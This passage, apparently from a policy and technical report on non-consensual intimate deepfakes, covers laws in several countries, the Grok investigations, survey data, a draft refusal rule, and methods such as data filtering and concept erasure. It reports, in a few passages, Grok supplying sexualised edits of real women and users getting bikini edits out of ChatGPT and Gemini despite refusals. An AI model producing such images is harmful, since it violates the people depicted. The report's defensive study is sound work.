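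No EU law sets a fixed deadline for taking down an intimate fake. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) say the rules fail victims partly for this reason and partly because victims have to find the pictures themselves. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The association was often indirect, as when a page placed a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait. They found manipulated pictures of eight members, all women, still online.

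### The United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law of 2025, covers what happens after an image is made. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, including a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real photograph. For a fake, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed in public or commercially what the image shows, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

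Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, which applies to services that mainly host users' posts. X is clearly one of them, but a generator that shows a picture only to the user who asked for it probably isn't. The Act also doesn't require generators to refuse to make any kind of image.

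States have tried to fill that gap. Minnesota's law against nudification tools goes further than the EU's in one respect, because it bans products that let users make intimate fakes. The EU requires only reasonable and adequate safeguards from general-purpose providers, which addresses much of the concern that no filter is perfect. The Minnesota law is on hold while xAI challenges it in court.

Other states have taken action against xAI without a law specific to image generators. California's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026. Oregon and Virginia sued its new owner, SpaceX, in November, so those suits are at an early stage. The proposed class action in California is further along. In these cases the company will have to defend its own conduct, and can't rely on the absence of a federal rule for generators.

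### The United Kingdom

British law applies earlier, when a user makes or asks for the picture. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, anyone in England and Wales who deliberately makes an intimate image of another person without consent, or solicits one, commits an offence unless they reasonably believed the person had agreed. According to Bailie's (2026) briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, only magistrates' courts, which hear less serious cases, can try the offence. Because soliciting an image is also an offence, a user can't easily escape liability by arguing that the chatbot made it.

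Bailie notes that Scotland has consulted on similar offences. South Korea is much stricter, with up to seven years in prison for creating a sexually explicit fake and up to three for possessing or watching one. Australia's federal law instead punishes sending the material, with up to six years in prison, or up to seven if the sender also created it.

The UK has also created offences of making or supplying tools that generate fake intimate images, known in law as "purported intimate images". The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on these offences. The department describes them as covering nudification tools, which suggests that they are aimed mainly at dedicated sites rather than general-purpose generators with working filters. The guidance has no statutory force, so the courts will decide which tools the offences cover.

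The Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and to remove it quickly once they know about it. Shultz and colleagues report that newly enacted rules set a 48-hour limit for removing AI-made intimate images, the same as in the United States.

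### Canada

Canada's privacy law requires companies to have a person's consent before collecting, using or disclosing their personal information, with some exceptions. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal information whether or not the person is dressed, so the law can apply to pictures that a ban on nudity would not cover.

In a June 2026 finding against xAI, the federal privacy commissioner held that the company had to prove its safeguards worked, and that having a filter was not enough. The commissioner's enforcement powers are weak, because the office can recommend changes and take a company to the Federal Court but can't impose fines itself.

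Criminal law is narrower. Canada's existing offence of sharing intimate images was written for real recordings, but Bill C-16, which the government introduced in December 2025, extends it to realistic fakes. The bill's treatment of "nearly nude" images matters a great deal for general-purpose generators because it affects whether the offence covers pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, which most other laws leave out.

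### The investigations into Grok

Four European regulators opened investigations into Grok's images early in 2026. The new EU ban did not apply until December, so each regulator has to use a law written for platforms or personal data.

| Regulator | Opened | Main question | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Whether X assessed the risks and protected UK users from illegal content | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
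| European Commission | 26 January | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February | Whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built in protections | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | 17 February | Whether X followed EU data protection law when Grok processed people's pictures | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

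Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies. The Irish authority has the EU data protection case because X's European company is based in Dublin.

Data protection laws cover a gap in the platform laws. Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act treated chatbots, so its case concerned X. Data protection authorities can act even if an image never appears on a platform, because their laws apply when a company processes a person's photograph.

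### A bikini edit of an actress

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an actress in an evening gown and asks a generator to put her in a bikini. The image is realistic, she has not agreed to it, and the user posts it on X. The outcome depends on small details of the garment, so the table includes two variants.

| Law | Ordinary bikini | Thong that exposes the buttocks | Transparent fabric that shows the nipples |
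|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | No | Yes | Yes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | No | Arguable |
| Creation offence in England and Wales | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Canada's Bill C-16 | Probably, if a bikini counts as "nearly nude" | Probably | Probably |

EU law is the clearest, because recital 12 expressly excludes from the ban realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity. A provider could therefore let its system edit pictures to show people in ordinary bikinis. It would risk breaking the ban if users could reliably get thongs or transparent bikinis instead. In early 2026, Grok's users obtained edits with more transparent fabric, among other changes.

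The edit would still need a label, because the AI Act's transparency rules have applied in full since 2 December and require providers to mark AI-made pictures in a form that other software can read. Stanciuc reports that missing labels can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers a picture only if it shows uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or sexual fluids or explicit conduct. Buttocks are not on the list, so the Act does not cover the thong picture. The actress could ask X to remove the ordinary bikini picture, but the 48-hour deadline would not apply. She might have a claim under a state law on the commercial use of her likeness if somebody used the picture in an advertisement.

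English law is broader and harder to predict. It treats breasts, buttocks and genitals as exposed even when only underwear covers them or when they are visible through wet or transparent clothing. A bikini covers about as much as underwear, but a court would have to decide whether to treat it the same way. The pose could also decide the case, since the law covers pictures of someone doing something a reasonable person would consider sexual.

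Under data protection law, the photograph is the actress's personal data however much skin it shows, so the companies need a lawful basis for processing it. A user who posts the result publicly would also find it hard to claim the exemption for purely personal activities. The actress's fame doesn't remove her protection, but regulators would have to weigh that protection against freedom of expression, particularly if the picture were satire.

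## Deciding which images of real people to refuse

The EU ban does not stop an image generator from putting an actress in an ordinary bikini without her permission, but most people would not allow it. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of American adults, 76% said it was unacceptable for publicly available AI tools to make "undressed" images of real adults, and 11% said it was acceptable. The question described these as pictures in underwear, lingerie or bikinis, without nudity. A company that wants to meet that expectation needs a rule that is stricter than the law and clear enough that a human reviewer and a machine would usually reach the same decision.

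### What the public would forbid

The American survey drew 1,082 people from an opt-in panel and gave each a random 10 of 15 items, so roughly 720 answered each one. Most respondents, 88%, opposed sexually explicit images of real adults made without consent. A smaller majority, 59%, would not allow realistic images of public figures at all, while 21% would. In Britain, during the Grok affair, YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons* found similar opposition to undressed images of adults (87%) but more to realistic images of public figures (72%). News coverage of the affair may explain some of that gap, or the two countries may differ.

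The question about undressed images did not mention consent, so the answers can't show whether people would stop a woman from altering her own holiday photo. The answers about public figures aren't evidence that people want to ban cartoons, because that question covered only realistic pictures.

Academic surveys have asked about consent more directly. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had made a deepfake of them without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making such images and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought them out. The sample was small and the situations were hypothetical, but because respondents objected to making the images as well as sharing them, a user's promise to keep an image private is a poor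 reason for a generator to grant an exception.

Henry, Beard and Berryessa surveyed more than 16,000 people for *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (2024). Respondents in every country considered such images harmful, women more so than men. In the survey, 2.2% said they had been victims and 1.8% admitted doing it to others. The second figure is probably too low, since people tend to under-report their own bad behaviour.

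### Three possible policies

A company can refuse every picture of a real person, refuse only sexualised ones, or allow public figures unless they opt out.

Refusing to depict any real person is the safest policy in theory. Nobody has to decide whether a costume is sexual, and the policy also stops other demeaning content, such as the videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI came close to it at the launch of Sora 2, when it restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person. But the policy also blocks family portraits, professional headshots and political cartoons. Joanne Jang, who then led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, makes the best case against it in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang argues that broad restrictions always feel safest because nobody sees the useful or funny pictures they prevent. This is a fair point about memes and portraits, but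 a much weaker one about sexualised pictures of people who haven't agreed to them.

Jang was defending the opt-out policy that OpenAI adopted for image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing 4o image generation* that this policy was much more permissive than the one for DALL·E, because OpenAI would no longer block images of adult public figures. Jang said OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it would let anyone its models could depict opt out.

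The opt-out list puts the work on the person depicted, who has to know that it exists. According to a comment from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. The list also does little for private individuals, whose likeness usually enters the system when somebody else uploads it. The company would have to collect their faces before it could recognise them.

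Sora 2 is a less clear example because accounts of its original rule differ. OpenAI protected living people who had not agreed to appear, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* describes an opt-out for celebrities that backfired. Michigan Public (2025) reports that within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would be able to opt in, instead of having to accept such portrayals by default.

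Another weakness of the opt-out policy is that somebody must decide who counts as a public figure. When two members of the Grok study's team independently sorted targets by public role, their agreement was only 0.441, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fontana and colleagues report that the two often disagreed over whether someone was a private individual or a content creator. A policy that protects private individuals and content creators differently would depend on one of the least reliable judgements in the study.

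Refusing only sexualised pictures of real people gives a celebrity and a schoolteacher the same protection, and still allows most portraits and satire. However, somebody has to define "sexualised", and the rule doesn't stop other insulting pictures, such as one of a real woman in a Nazi uniform. It is still the best starting point for preventing sexualised abuse. A company can also let public figures opt out of ordinary realistic pictures, but it should refuse sexualised pictures of anyone, whether or not they have opted out.

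### What OpenAI and xAI publish

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" and the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate rules with one set for all its products. The latest revision mostly concerned training other models, protections for minors and high-stakes uses.

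This text does not make clear whether a user may turn a colleague's photograph into a bikini picture. "Intimate" could mean nudity or something broader, and the clause on likeness seems to leave out pictures that are obviously fake. OpenAI's guidance *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) was stricter and simpler. It prohibited editing pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent", which, taken literally, would cover removing a stranger from the background of a holiday photo.

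xAI changed its wording more. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from January of that year, banned depicting people "in a pornographic manner" and violating their privacy or right of publicity. "Pornographic" is a poor test for this purpose, because it describes how explicit a picture is and not whether the person agreed. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, note that activists object to the phrase "deepfake pornography" because it falsely implies consent. A bikini edit would probably have escaped the ban anyway.

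SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), published under the company's new name and in force since 14 August, keeps that clause. It adds a ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons" and on other alterations that show a real person "in an intimate or sexual context". xAI had added this wording by 12 July, when the archive ConductAtlas (2026) first captured it. The new clause is broad enough to cover costumes and poses, and is clearer on this point than OpenAI's.

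Clear wording does not guarantee that a policy will work. Microsoft's ban on non-consensual sexual images did not prevent the Swift pictures of 2024. ChatGPT and Gemini refused the Reuters reporters' requests, but Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's finding that people had used both to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. These published policies mostly list what users may not do. Reviewers and filters need something more like instructions, with each ambiguous word defined.

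### Why careful people disagree

The Grok study tested such instructions, because the three researchers who labelled the same 200 conversations worked from the text that Qwen3.5 had received. Their agreement on whether the user had requested an intimate image, 0.725, was about the same as the 0.736 on whether Grok had supplied one. The score is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

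If two researchers would give the same answer half the time by chance, a κ of 0.736 means they disagreed on about 13% of conversations. Reviewers would disagree less often in daily work, because the sample contained far more suspicious conversations than ordinary traffic does.

The reasons for the disagreements are more useful than the score. Sometimes a picture was missing or the conversation gave too little context, which better wording can't fix. The researchers were also unsure who was real and what was intimate, and sometimes could not tell whether the pictures before and after the edit showed the same person. Fontana's team had let each annotator decide what "intimate" meant. A company can do better by deciding these points in advance.

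### Who counts as a real person

It is easiest to tell that a person is real when the request names them. Photographs are harder to judge because a convincing face may belong to someone who doesn't exist. An image generator should by default treat every realistic person in an uploaded photograph as real. Some users will then be unable to sexualise their own invented characters, but that loss is small compared with the harm of sexualising a real stranger by mistake. If an edit changes the face only a little, the result should still count as an image of the original person.

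Companies should judge look-alikes by the finished picture. If an ordinary viewer would recognise a particular singer, the rule on real people should apply even if the request didn't name her. A chance resemblance to a private person is different, because neither the user nor the company could know about it. The company can act when that person complains.

The dead can't consent to sexualised images, and such images can hurt their relatives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reports that when OpenAI paused depictions of King, it said the person or their relatives should have the final say over a likeness. In the American YouGov survey, 55% called it unacceptable for filmmakers to re-create dead actors with AI, and 20% called it acceptable. Michigan Public notes that in California the rights to a celebrity's likeness last for 70 years after death.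 A generator could apply the same limit to sexualised pictures, which would mean refusing those of Marilyn Monroe until 2032 but allowing those of Cleopatra.

### What counts as sexualised

Nudity and sexual activity are fairly easy to define. Underwear, swimwear and tight or transparent clothes are harder, since a bikini is ordinary in an image of someone at a pool but humiliating in an image of a colleague at her desk, even though both show the same amount of skin.

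Under a better test, an edit sexualises someone if it leaves them more exposed or more sexually posed than in the original photograph. Each result should be compared with that original rather than the previous edit, because a series of small changes could otherwise pass one at a time. The comparison should also include the pose, camera angle and setting, so that moving someone from an office to a bed can count even if their clothes stay the same.

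When a user supplies only words, the reviewer has no original image for comparison but can ask what people normally wear and do in the requested setting. For example, a singer at a festival may well wear a sequinned bodysuit but would not normally strip.

Body edits need a narrower test. Jang says OpenAI's model used to refuse requests to make somebody heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. The test should allow changes to a person's weight but not the enlargement of a woman's breasts for sexual effect. Some cases will be doubtful, and a list of examples would help reviewers decide them consistently.

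### How someone could prove consent

A user's word is weak evidence. Fontana and colleagues could not verify Grok users' claims to be the person pictured, and a tick box, like those on the nudification sites, only records the same claim.

A live check would be stronger. The person would turn on a camera, follow an unpredictable instruction and let the system compare their face with the photograph. They would then consent to a described kind of picture, such as one in swimwear, and could withdraw consent later. If the photograph showed two people, both would have to do this.

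Even a live check only proves that the right person was present. It can't rule out an abusive partner standing behind the camera, and it requires people to hand over a scan of their face. A general-purpose company could reasonably use live checks for pictures in swimwear and underwear but refuse to make nude pictures even with consent. Adults who want those would have to go to a specialised service with better checks, which is a real restriction on their freedom.

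### Which exceptions to allow

Most legitimate uses need no exception, because they already pass the comparison with the original. A woman can brighten her own beach photograph without any check, since the edit doesn't expose her further. A newspaper can crop a picture of topless protesters if the product accepts nude uploads. A reporter covering the Grok affair doesn't need to generate a new sexualised picture of one of the victims.

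Medical images rarely need to show a real person either. A textbook drawing of a breast examination can show an invented patient. Someone who wants to preview reconstructive surgery on her own body needs to use her own photograph, but her clinic can offer the preview with proper consent and medical privacy.

Art is more difficult because a general-purpose generator can't distinguish a photographer's nude portrait of a consenting model from a stolen private picture. Refusing to edit either will frustrate some photographers who want to retouch their work, but they can still use ordinary editing software.

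### A draft rule

These choices fit into six instructions:

1. Treat as real anyone the request names, anyone who looks real in a supplied photograph, and anyone an ordinary viewer would recognise in the result. Include people who died within the past 70 years.
2. Do not show a real person naked or in sexual activity.
3. Do not make a real person more exposed or more sexual than in the first photograph supplied. If there is no photograph, compare the picture with what people normally wear and do in the requested setting.
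4. Allow swimwear or underwear that instruction 3 would block if everyone whose appearance changes has passed a live check and agreed to it.
5. Treat the removal of a religious head covering as undressing.
6. If it is unclear whether someone is real, assume that they are. If it is unclear whether a change is sexual, leave the clothes and pose as they were, or draw ordinary clothes.

The table compares this draft with a crude rule that refuses any real person in swimwear, underwear or nothing.

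| Request | Crude rule | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a serving president as a toddler having a tantrum | Allow | Allow |
| Sharpen a photograph of a swimmer at a race | Refuse | Allow |
| Put a colleague from an office photograph in a fetish costume that covers her from neck to ankle | Allow | Refuse |
| Show the user, from a photograph said to be their own, in a swimsuit they may buy | Refuse | Allow after a live check |
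| Draw a named singer performing at a festival | Allow | Allow, in normal stage clothes |
| Show an actor who died in 2005 in an invented nude scene | Refuse | Refuse |

A rule that blocks images according to how much skin they show makes two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it refuses to sharpen a photograph of a swimmer, because sharpening doesn't change how the photograph presents her. It also misses a picture that uses a costume to sexualise a colleague while showing hardly any skin.

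Whether to allow the swimsuit request depends on who is asking, and the company can't tell that from the photograph. If the user declines the live check, the product can show the swimsuit on an invented person. The festival request is innocent, so the draft allows it, but the company must still check that the finished picture doesn't show the singer undressed.

Refusing every image of a real person would block all six requests. An opt-out policy would let the president block the cartoon, and it would not protect the colleague without a separate ban on sexualised images.

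### Satire and women's control over their own images

Strict rules on likeness can protect powerful people from mockery. Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* imagines a president threatening AI companies until half their generators mock only the other party and the rest refuse to show real people. This is a serious objection to giving public figures a veto over every picture. It is also a good reason to distrust the SpaceXSI clause against "portraying them in a false light", since most caricatures do that and a company could enforce the clause against whichever jokes it disliked.

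The draft rule gives politicians no such veto. A satirist can show the president as old, fat, cowardly or a two-year-old. But the rule would block a cartoon of the president as the emperor with no clothes, even though it makes a political point and need not be erotic. A company could add an exception for comic nudes of people in high office that are obviously drawings, but its reviewers would then have to agree on what is comic.

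The exception for sexual satire of politicians should not extend to realistic pictures, because it would probably expose mostly women to abuse. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation that found intimate fakes of 26 members of the US Congress on deepfake sites, 25 of them women.

The other objection is that strict rules treat women's bodies as a problem and take away women's control over their own pictures. A crude rule does this if it stops a swimmer from retouching her race photo or a lingerie seller from editing her catalogue. The draft avoids many of these mistaken refusals by comparing each edit with the original, and the live check lets women approve more revealing changes themselves.

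Adult content creators would still lose something under the draft, which rules out nudity even when they consent. They also have reason to want protection, because Grok's users targeted them too, and selling sexual pictures of themselves does not give strangers permission to make others.

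## Changing the model through data filtering and concept removal

A developer can partly enforce a rule against sexualised pictures within the image generator itself by filtering the training data, removing a concept such as nudity from the trained model, or training the language model that plans the picture to decline requests that break the rule.

### How a data filter works

OpenAI has described how it filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. It defined the sexual and violent content it wanted to remove, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each, and trained classifiers on them. People then labelled pictures the classifiers had flagged, which reduced false alarms. To reduce misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifiers to find the pictures they often missed, searched the data for similar pictures and had people label those too.

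A classifier gives every picture a score, and the developer decides how high a score leads to removal. OpenAI chose a strict threshold because it could train the model on more data later, but would find it much harder to remove what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures did not break any rules. To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When prompted for explicit pictures, the copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit pictures than the other copy.

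OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data. Before this step the model sometimes copied a training picture, but a search of 50,000 requests afterwards found no copies. Removing duplicates could matter for celebrities, because a model is most likely to memorise pictures like a fake nude that many websites have reposted.

### Fewer women and worse anatomy

As a side effect, the strict filter cut the number of captions containing "woman" by 14%, but those containing "man" by only 6%. When OpenAI asked for a picture of a chief executive, the unfiltered model drew mostly men and the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in more sexualised contexts than men, and that the classifiers might be biased.

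Its remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training:

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) ÷ P(filtered | picture)

The two probabilities come from another classifier, which estimates whether a picture came from the original data or the filtered data. If it gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the original data, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the picture counts four times. Pictures resembling those the filter removed therefore count for more. With these weights, the changes for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%.

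Filtering caused a different problem in Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2.0, also released in 2022. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the filter's threshold was 0.1, so it removed any picture that the classifier rated more than 10% likely to be unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says this drastically reduced the number of people in the data, which made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, Stability AI raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained the model further. The resulting version 2.1 drew better anatomy and hands.

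The strict filter had not eliminated nudity either. Gandikota and Materzyńska's team, whose removal method is described below, gave several models the same 4,703 requests and counted the pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4, trained on largely unfiltered data, produced 796, and version 2.0 produced 417. Retraining had taken some 200,000 hours of processor time and removed only about half of these pictures. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that version 2.1 drew nude women when a request mentioned an artist known for erotic comics, even if the request also asked for clothes.

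### Filtering practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent public datasets combine several classifiers. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large open training set for image generators, removed a picture if any one of its classifiers flagged it. This catches more sexual pictures but also wrongly removes more harmless ones. This filter and an earlier safety check on part of the data together removed 2.1% of the pictures, leaving 118.6 million. The team then inspected the pictures most similar to a small set of known sexual ones and found nothing else harmful, but this check would miss kinds of harmful picture that the set lacked.

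*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) set a filtering threshold of 0.2 for its training pictures, twice as permissive as Stable Diffusion 2.0's, and kept more than 90% of them. According to the study, makers of image generators usually don't disclose details of their training data. Outsiders comparing two commercial products therefore can't tell which company filtered its data more carefully, and have to judge by the pictures the products generate.

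Filtering seems to affect how people use a model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compared generations of Stable Diffusion and found that people used the filtered generation much less for sexual content. Stability AI then appears to have resumed training on such content with SDXL in 2023. The comparison covers only three generations, and other changes may have contributed to the difference. For instance, Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 also made it harder to generate images of celebrities, which Stability AI's founder attributed to a new way of processing requests, not to filtering.

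Removing existing fake nudes of celebrities from the training data would not be enough to prevent new ones, because a generator can combine a face from one picture with a body from another. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), which studies another kind of abuse, likewise found that filtering makes direct misuse harder but that a model can still recombine what is left. A developer who wants to keep faces in the data must therefore filter out nudity in general, including nudes of models who consented.

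### Erased Stable Diffusion step by step

Concept removal avoids retraining the model from scratch. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs only a short description of the concept, such as "nudity", and no new pictures.

The method starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other learns to avoid the concept:

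1. The learning copy partly draws a picture of the concept, stopping while the picture is still noisy.
2. The frozen copy looks at this noisy picture and predicts the noise in it twice, once with the concept's name as the request and once with an empty request.
3. The difference between the two predictions represents the concept. The method subtracts it from the prediction for the empty request.
4. Training adjusts the learning copy so that its own prediction for the concept moves closer to the result.

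The researchers repeated this 1,000 times. The training target is:

ε_new(x, c, t) ← ε_old(x, t) − η × [ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

x is the noisy picture, c is the text naming the concept, and t is the drawing step, which determines how much noise remains. ε_old is the noise the frozen copy predicts when given the concept's name, if c appears in the brackets, or an empty request, if it doesn't. ε_new is the learning copy's prediction, η is the strength of the removal, and the arrow means training pushes the left side towards the right side.

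This is the guidance formula with a minus sign. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of the difference that a request makes, and ESD teaches the model to subtract it. Suppose that, for one number in the picture's grid, the frozen copy predicts 0.5 with an empty request and 0.8 with "nudity". At a strength of 1, the new target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If a user then asks for nudity with a guidance scale of 7.5, the old model's guided prediction would have been 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.75. Assuming the prediction for an empty request hasn't changed, the new model's is 0.5 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −1.75, so guidance now pushes the picture away from the concept as strongly as it used to push towards it.

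In terms of probabilities, the aim is:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) ÷ P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(x) is how likely the old model was to draw picture x, and P_old(c | x) is how well the concept's name describes that picture. The better the name fits, the rarer the picture becomes, but its probability never reaches zero. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), co-written by some of ESD's inventors, suggests that removal methods may work either by making the concept less likely or by disrupting the guidance that leads to it. In the second case, the model may still contain most of what it learned about the concept.

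### Which layers to change, and how strongly

The effect depends on which part of the network the training changes. Cross-attention layers feed the words of a request into the image-making process. Changing only these layers affects pictures mainly when the request mentions the concept, so Gandikota and colleagues recommend this method for removing a named artist's style. To remove nudity, which can appear even when the request doesn't mention it, they change the other layers. When they changed those other layers to remove Van Gogh's style, pictures in other artists' styles also became less distinctive.

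At a strength of 1, ESD reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stronger settings removed more nudity but made the model worse at generating ordinary objects. The researchers measured this decline by generating pictures of ten kinds of object and checking how often a classifier recognised them.

| Strength (η) | Nudity removed | Loss of recognition for ordinary objects |
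|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 83% to 92% made the damage nearly five times as large. Some concepts also survived in part. After the researchers removed "church", the model often left out the crosses but still drew churches.

Removing nudity from a model is most likely to damage its pictures of people. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports that simple forms of removal also reduce the quality of pictures of a "woman" or a "person". A developer should therefore test portraits as well as unrelated objects such as golf balls.

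### Closed-form editing

Closed-form editing is faster because it calculates the change directly instead of training the model in small steps. It changes two tables of numbers in each cross-attention layer, called the key and value matrices, which convert the words of a request into a form that the drawing network can use. *SPEED* (2025) describes the general approach. The developer chooses an anchor for each target, meaning a harmless concept to put in its place, and a set of concepts to protect. The calculation then finds the new matrix W_new that makes this total as small as possible:

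total error = sum of ‖W_new × target − W_old × anchor‖² + sum of ‖W_new × protected − W_old × protected‖²

W_old is the original matrix. Target, anchor and protected are the lists of numbers that represent the target, anchor and protected words, and ‖ ‖² means squaring every number and adding up the squares. The first sum is small when the model treats a star's name like the anchor, which might be "a woman". The second is small when it treats the protected words as it did before.

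After a single edit to remove a concept, other wordings can still produce the same picture. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) searches the edited model for a representation that still produces the concept, removes that as well, and repeats the process. This makes the removal more thorough, but each edit still changes how the model processes a request and leaves what it has learned about bodies intact.

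### SafeGen removes the picture instead of the word

Word-based methods have to anticipate every name or phrase that might lead to nudity. To avoid this, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeGen*, changed the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another without using the request.

The researchers used 100 sets of three pictures: a nude, the same picture with the nudity covered by a thick mosaic, and an ordinary photograph of people. They added noise to the pictures and, using an empty prompt throughout, trained the model to turn the noisy nude into the mosaic version and to restore the ordinary photograph. The ordinary photograph had nine times as much weight as the mosaic in the training error, which protected the quality of harmless pictures.

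Afterwards, the model tends to blur an image that starts to turn into a nude, whatever the prompt said. This is closer to the protection needed in the festival video case, because that request didn't mention undressing. A blurred image of the singer would still be a failure, but it would do far less harm.

### Measured results

Li and Yang's team compared the methods by counting the exposed body parts that the NudeNet detector found in the pictures. The percentages below are the reductions in that count compared with the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column gives the FID, a standard score for how much a set of generated pictures of everyday scenes differs from real photographs; lower is better.

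| Model | Deliberately disguised requests | Sexual requests written by users | Captions of pornographic pictures | FID on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.05 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (filtered data) | 64.9% | 47.5% | 66.4% | 18.27 |
| ESD | 84.2% | 63.9% | 74.4% | 20.36 |
| SafeGen | 98.2% | 92.7% | 99.4% | 20.31 |

SafeGen did best by a wide margin and barely damaged ordinary pictures. But the paper describes ESD as changing the cross-attention layers, which ESD's inventors advise against for nudity. If the team tested that version, the comparison is unfair to ESD.

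SafeGen did less well in other researchers' tests. *SafeGuider* (2025) found that it removed between 59% and 92% of nudity, depending on the requests, and *PromptSafe* (2025) says that SafeGen often produces vague or empty pictures. *PromptSafe*'s comparison also covered violent, political and disturbing content. In that test, 11.07% of pictures from a model with closed-form editing were unsafe, against 2.36% with PromptSafe's own method. Each paper reports that its new method beats the older ones, so a method's results in a rival's test are probably a better guide to how it will perform in practice than the results in its own paper.

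These tests also measure nudity, not sexualisation. *Haste Makes Waste?* uses NudeNet to count five kinds of exposure, all of them bare genitals, breasts, buttocks or anuses. A model could therefore score 99% on such a test and still put people in the sexualised outfits that Grok's users often asked for. The tests also used models that generate images from text, so they are only indirect evidence about editing a real photograph.

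### Nudity, named celebrities and private people

The best method depends on what the developer wants to prevent.

| Aim | Most suitable change to the model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No nudity of anyone | Data filtering, then SafeGen or ESD without the cross-attention layers | Clothed but sexualised pictures |
| No pictures of one named celebrity | ESD on the cross-attention layers, or closed-form editing | Photographs of the celebrity that users supply |
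| No sexualised pictures of private people | Removing nudity, and training the system to decline | Requests that the system misjudges |

Removing nudity from a model protects everyone equally, and nobody has to work out whether the person in a picture is real. It also rules out nude art and nude pictures of invented adults, so it doesn't suit a company that wants to allow them.

Removing a celebrity from the model suits a policy that lets public figures opt out of all pictures. It is too broad for a rule against sexualised pictures, because it also blocks pictures of a singer in her usual stage clothes and cartoons of a president. The evidence that it works for celebrities is also indirect, since Gandikota's team tested the removal of artists' styles rather than celebrities' faces.

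Removing a long list of names is also difficult because, as *SPEED* points out, each additional target adds a little error to the protected concepts, and these errors accumulate. A list would also miss most victims. Cui and colleagues found 2,700 different celebrities in the sexual fakes they collected from 4chan. The 50 most frequent accounted for 38% of the celebrity material, and celebrities for 44% of all the material, so removing those 50 names perfectly would have covered about 17% of the total. Most of the other targets were private people, whose names and faces cannot be removed from a model that never learned them.

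### Training the system to decline

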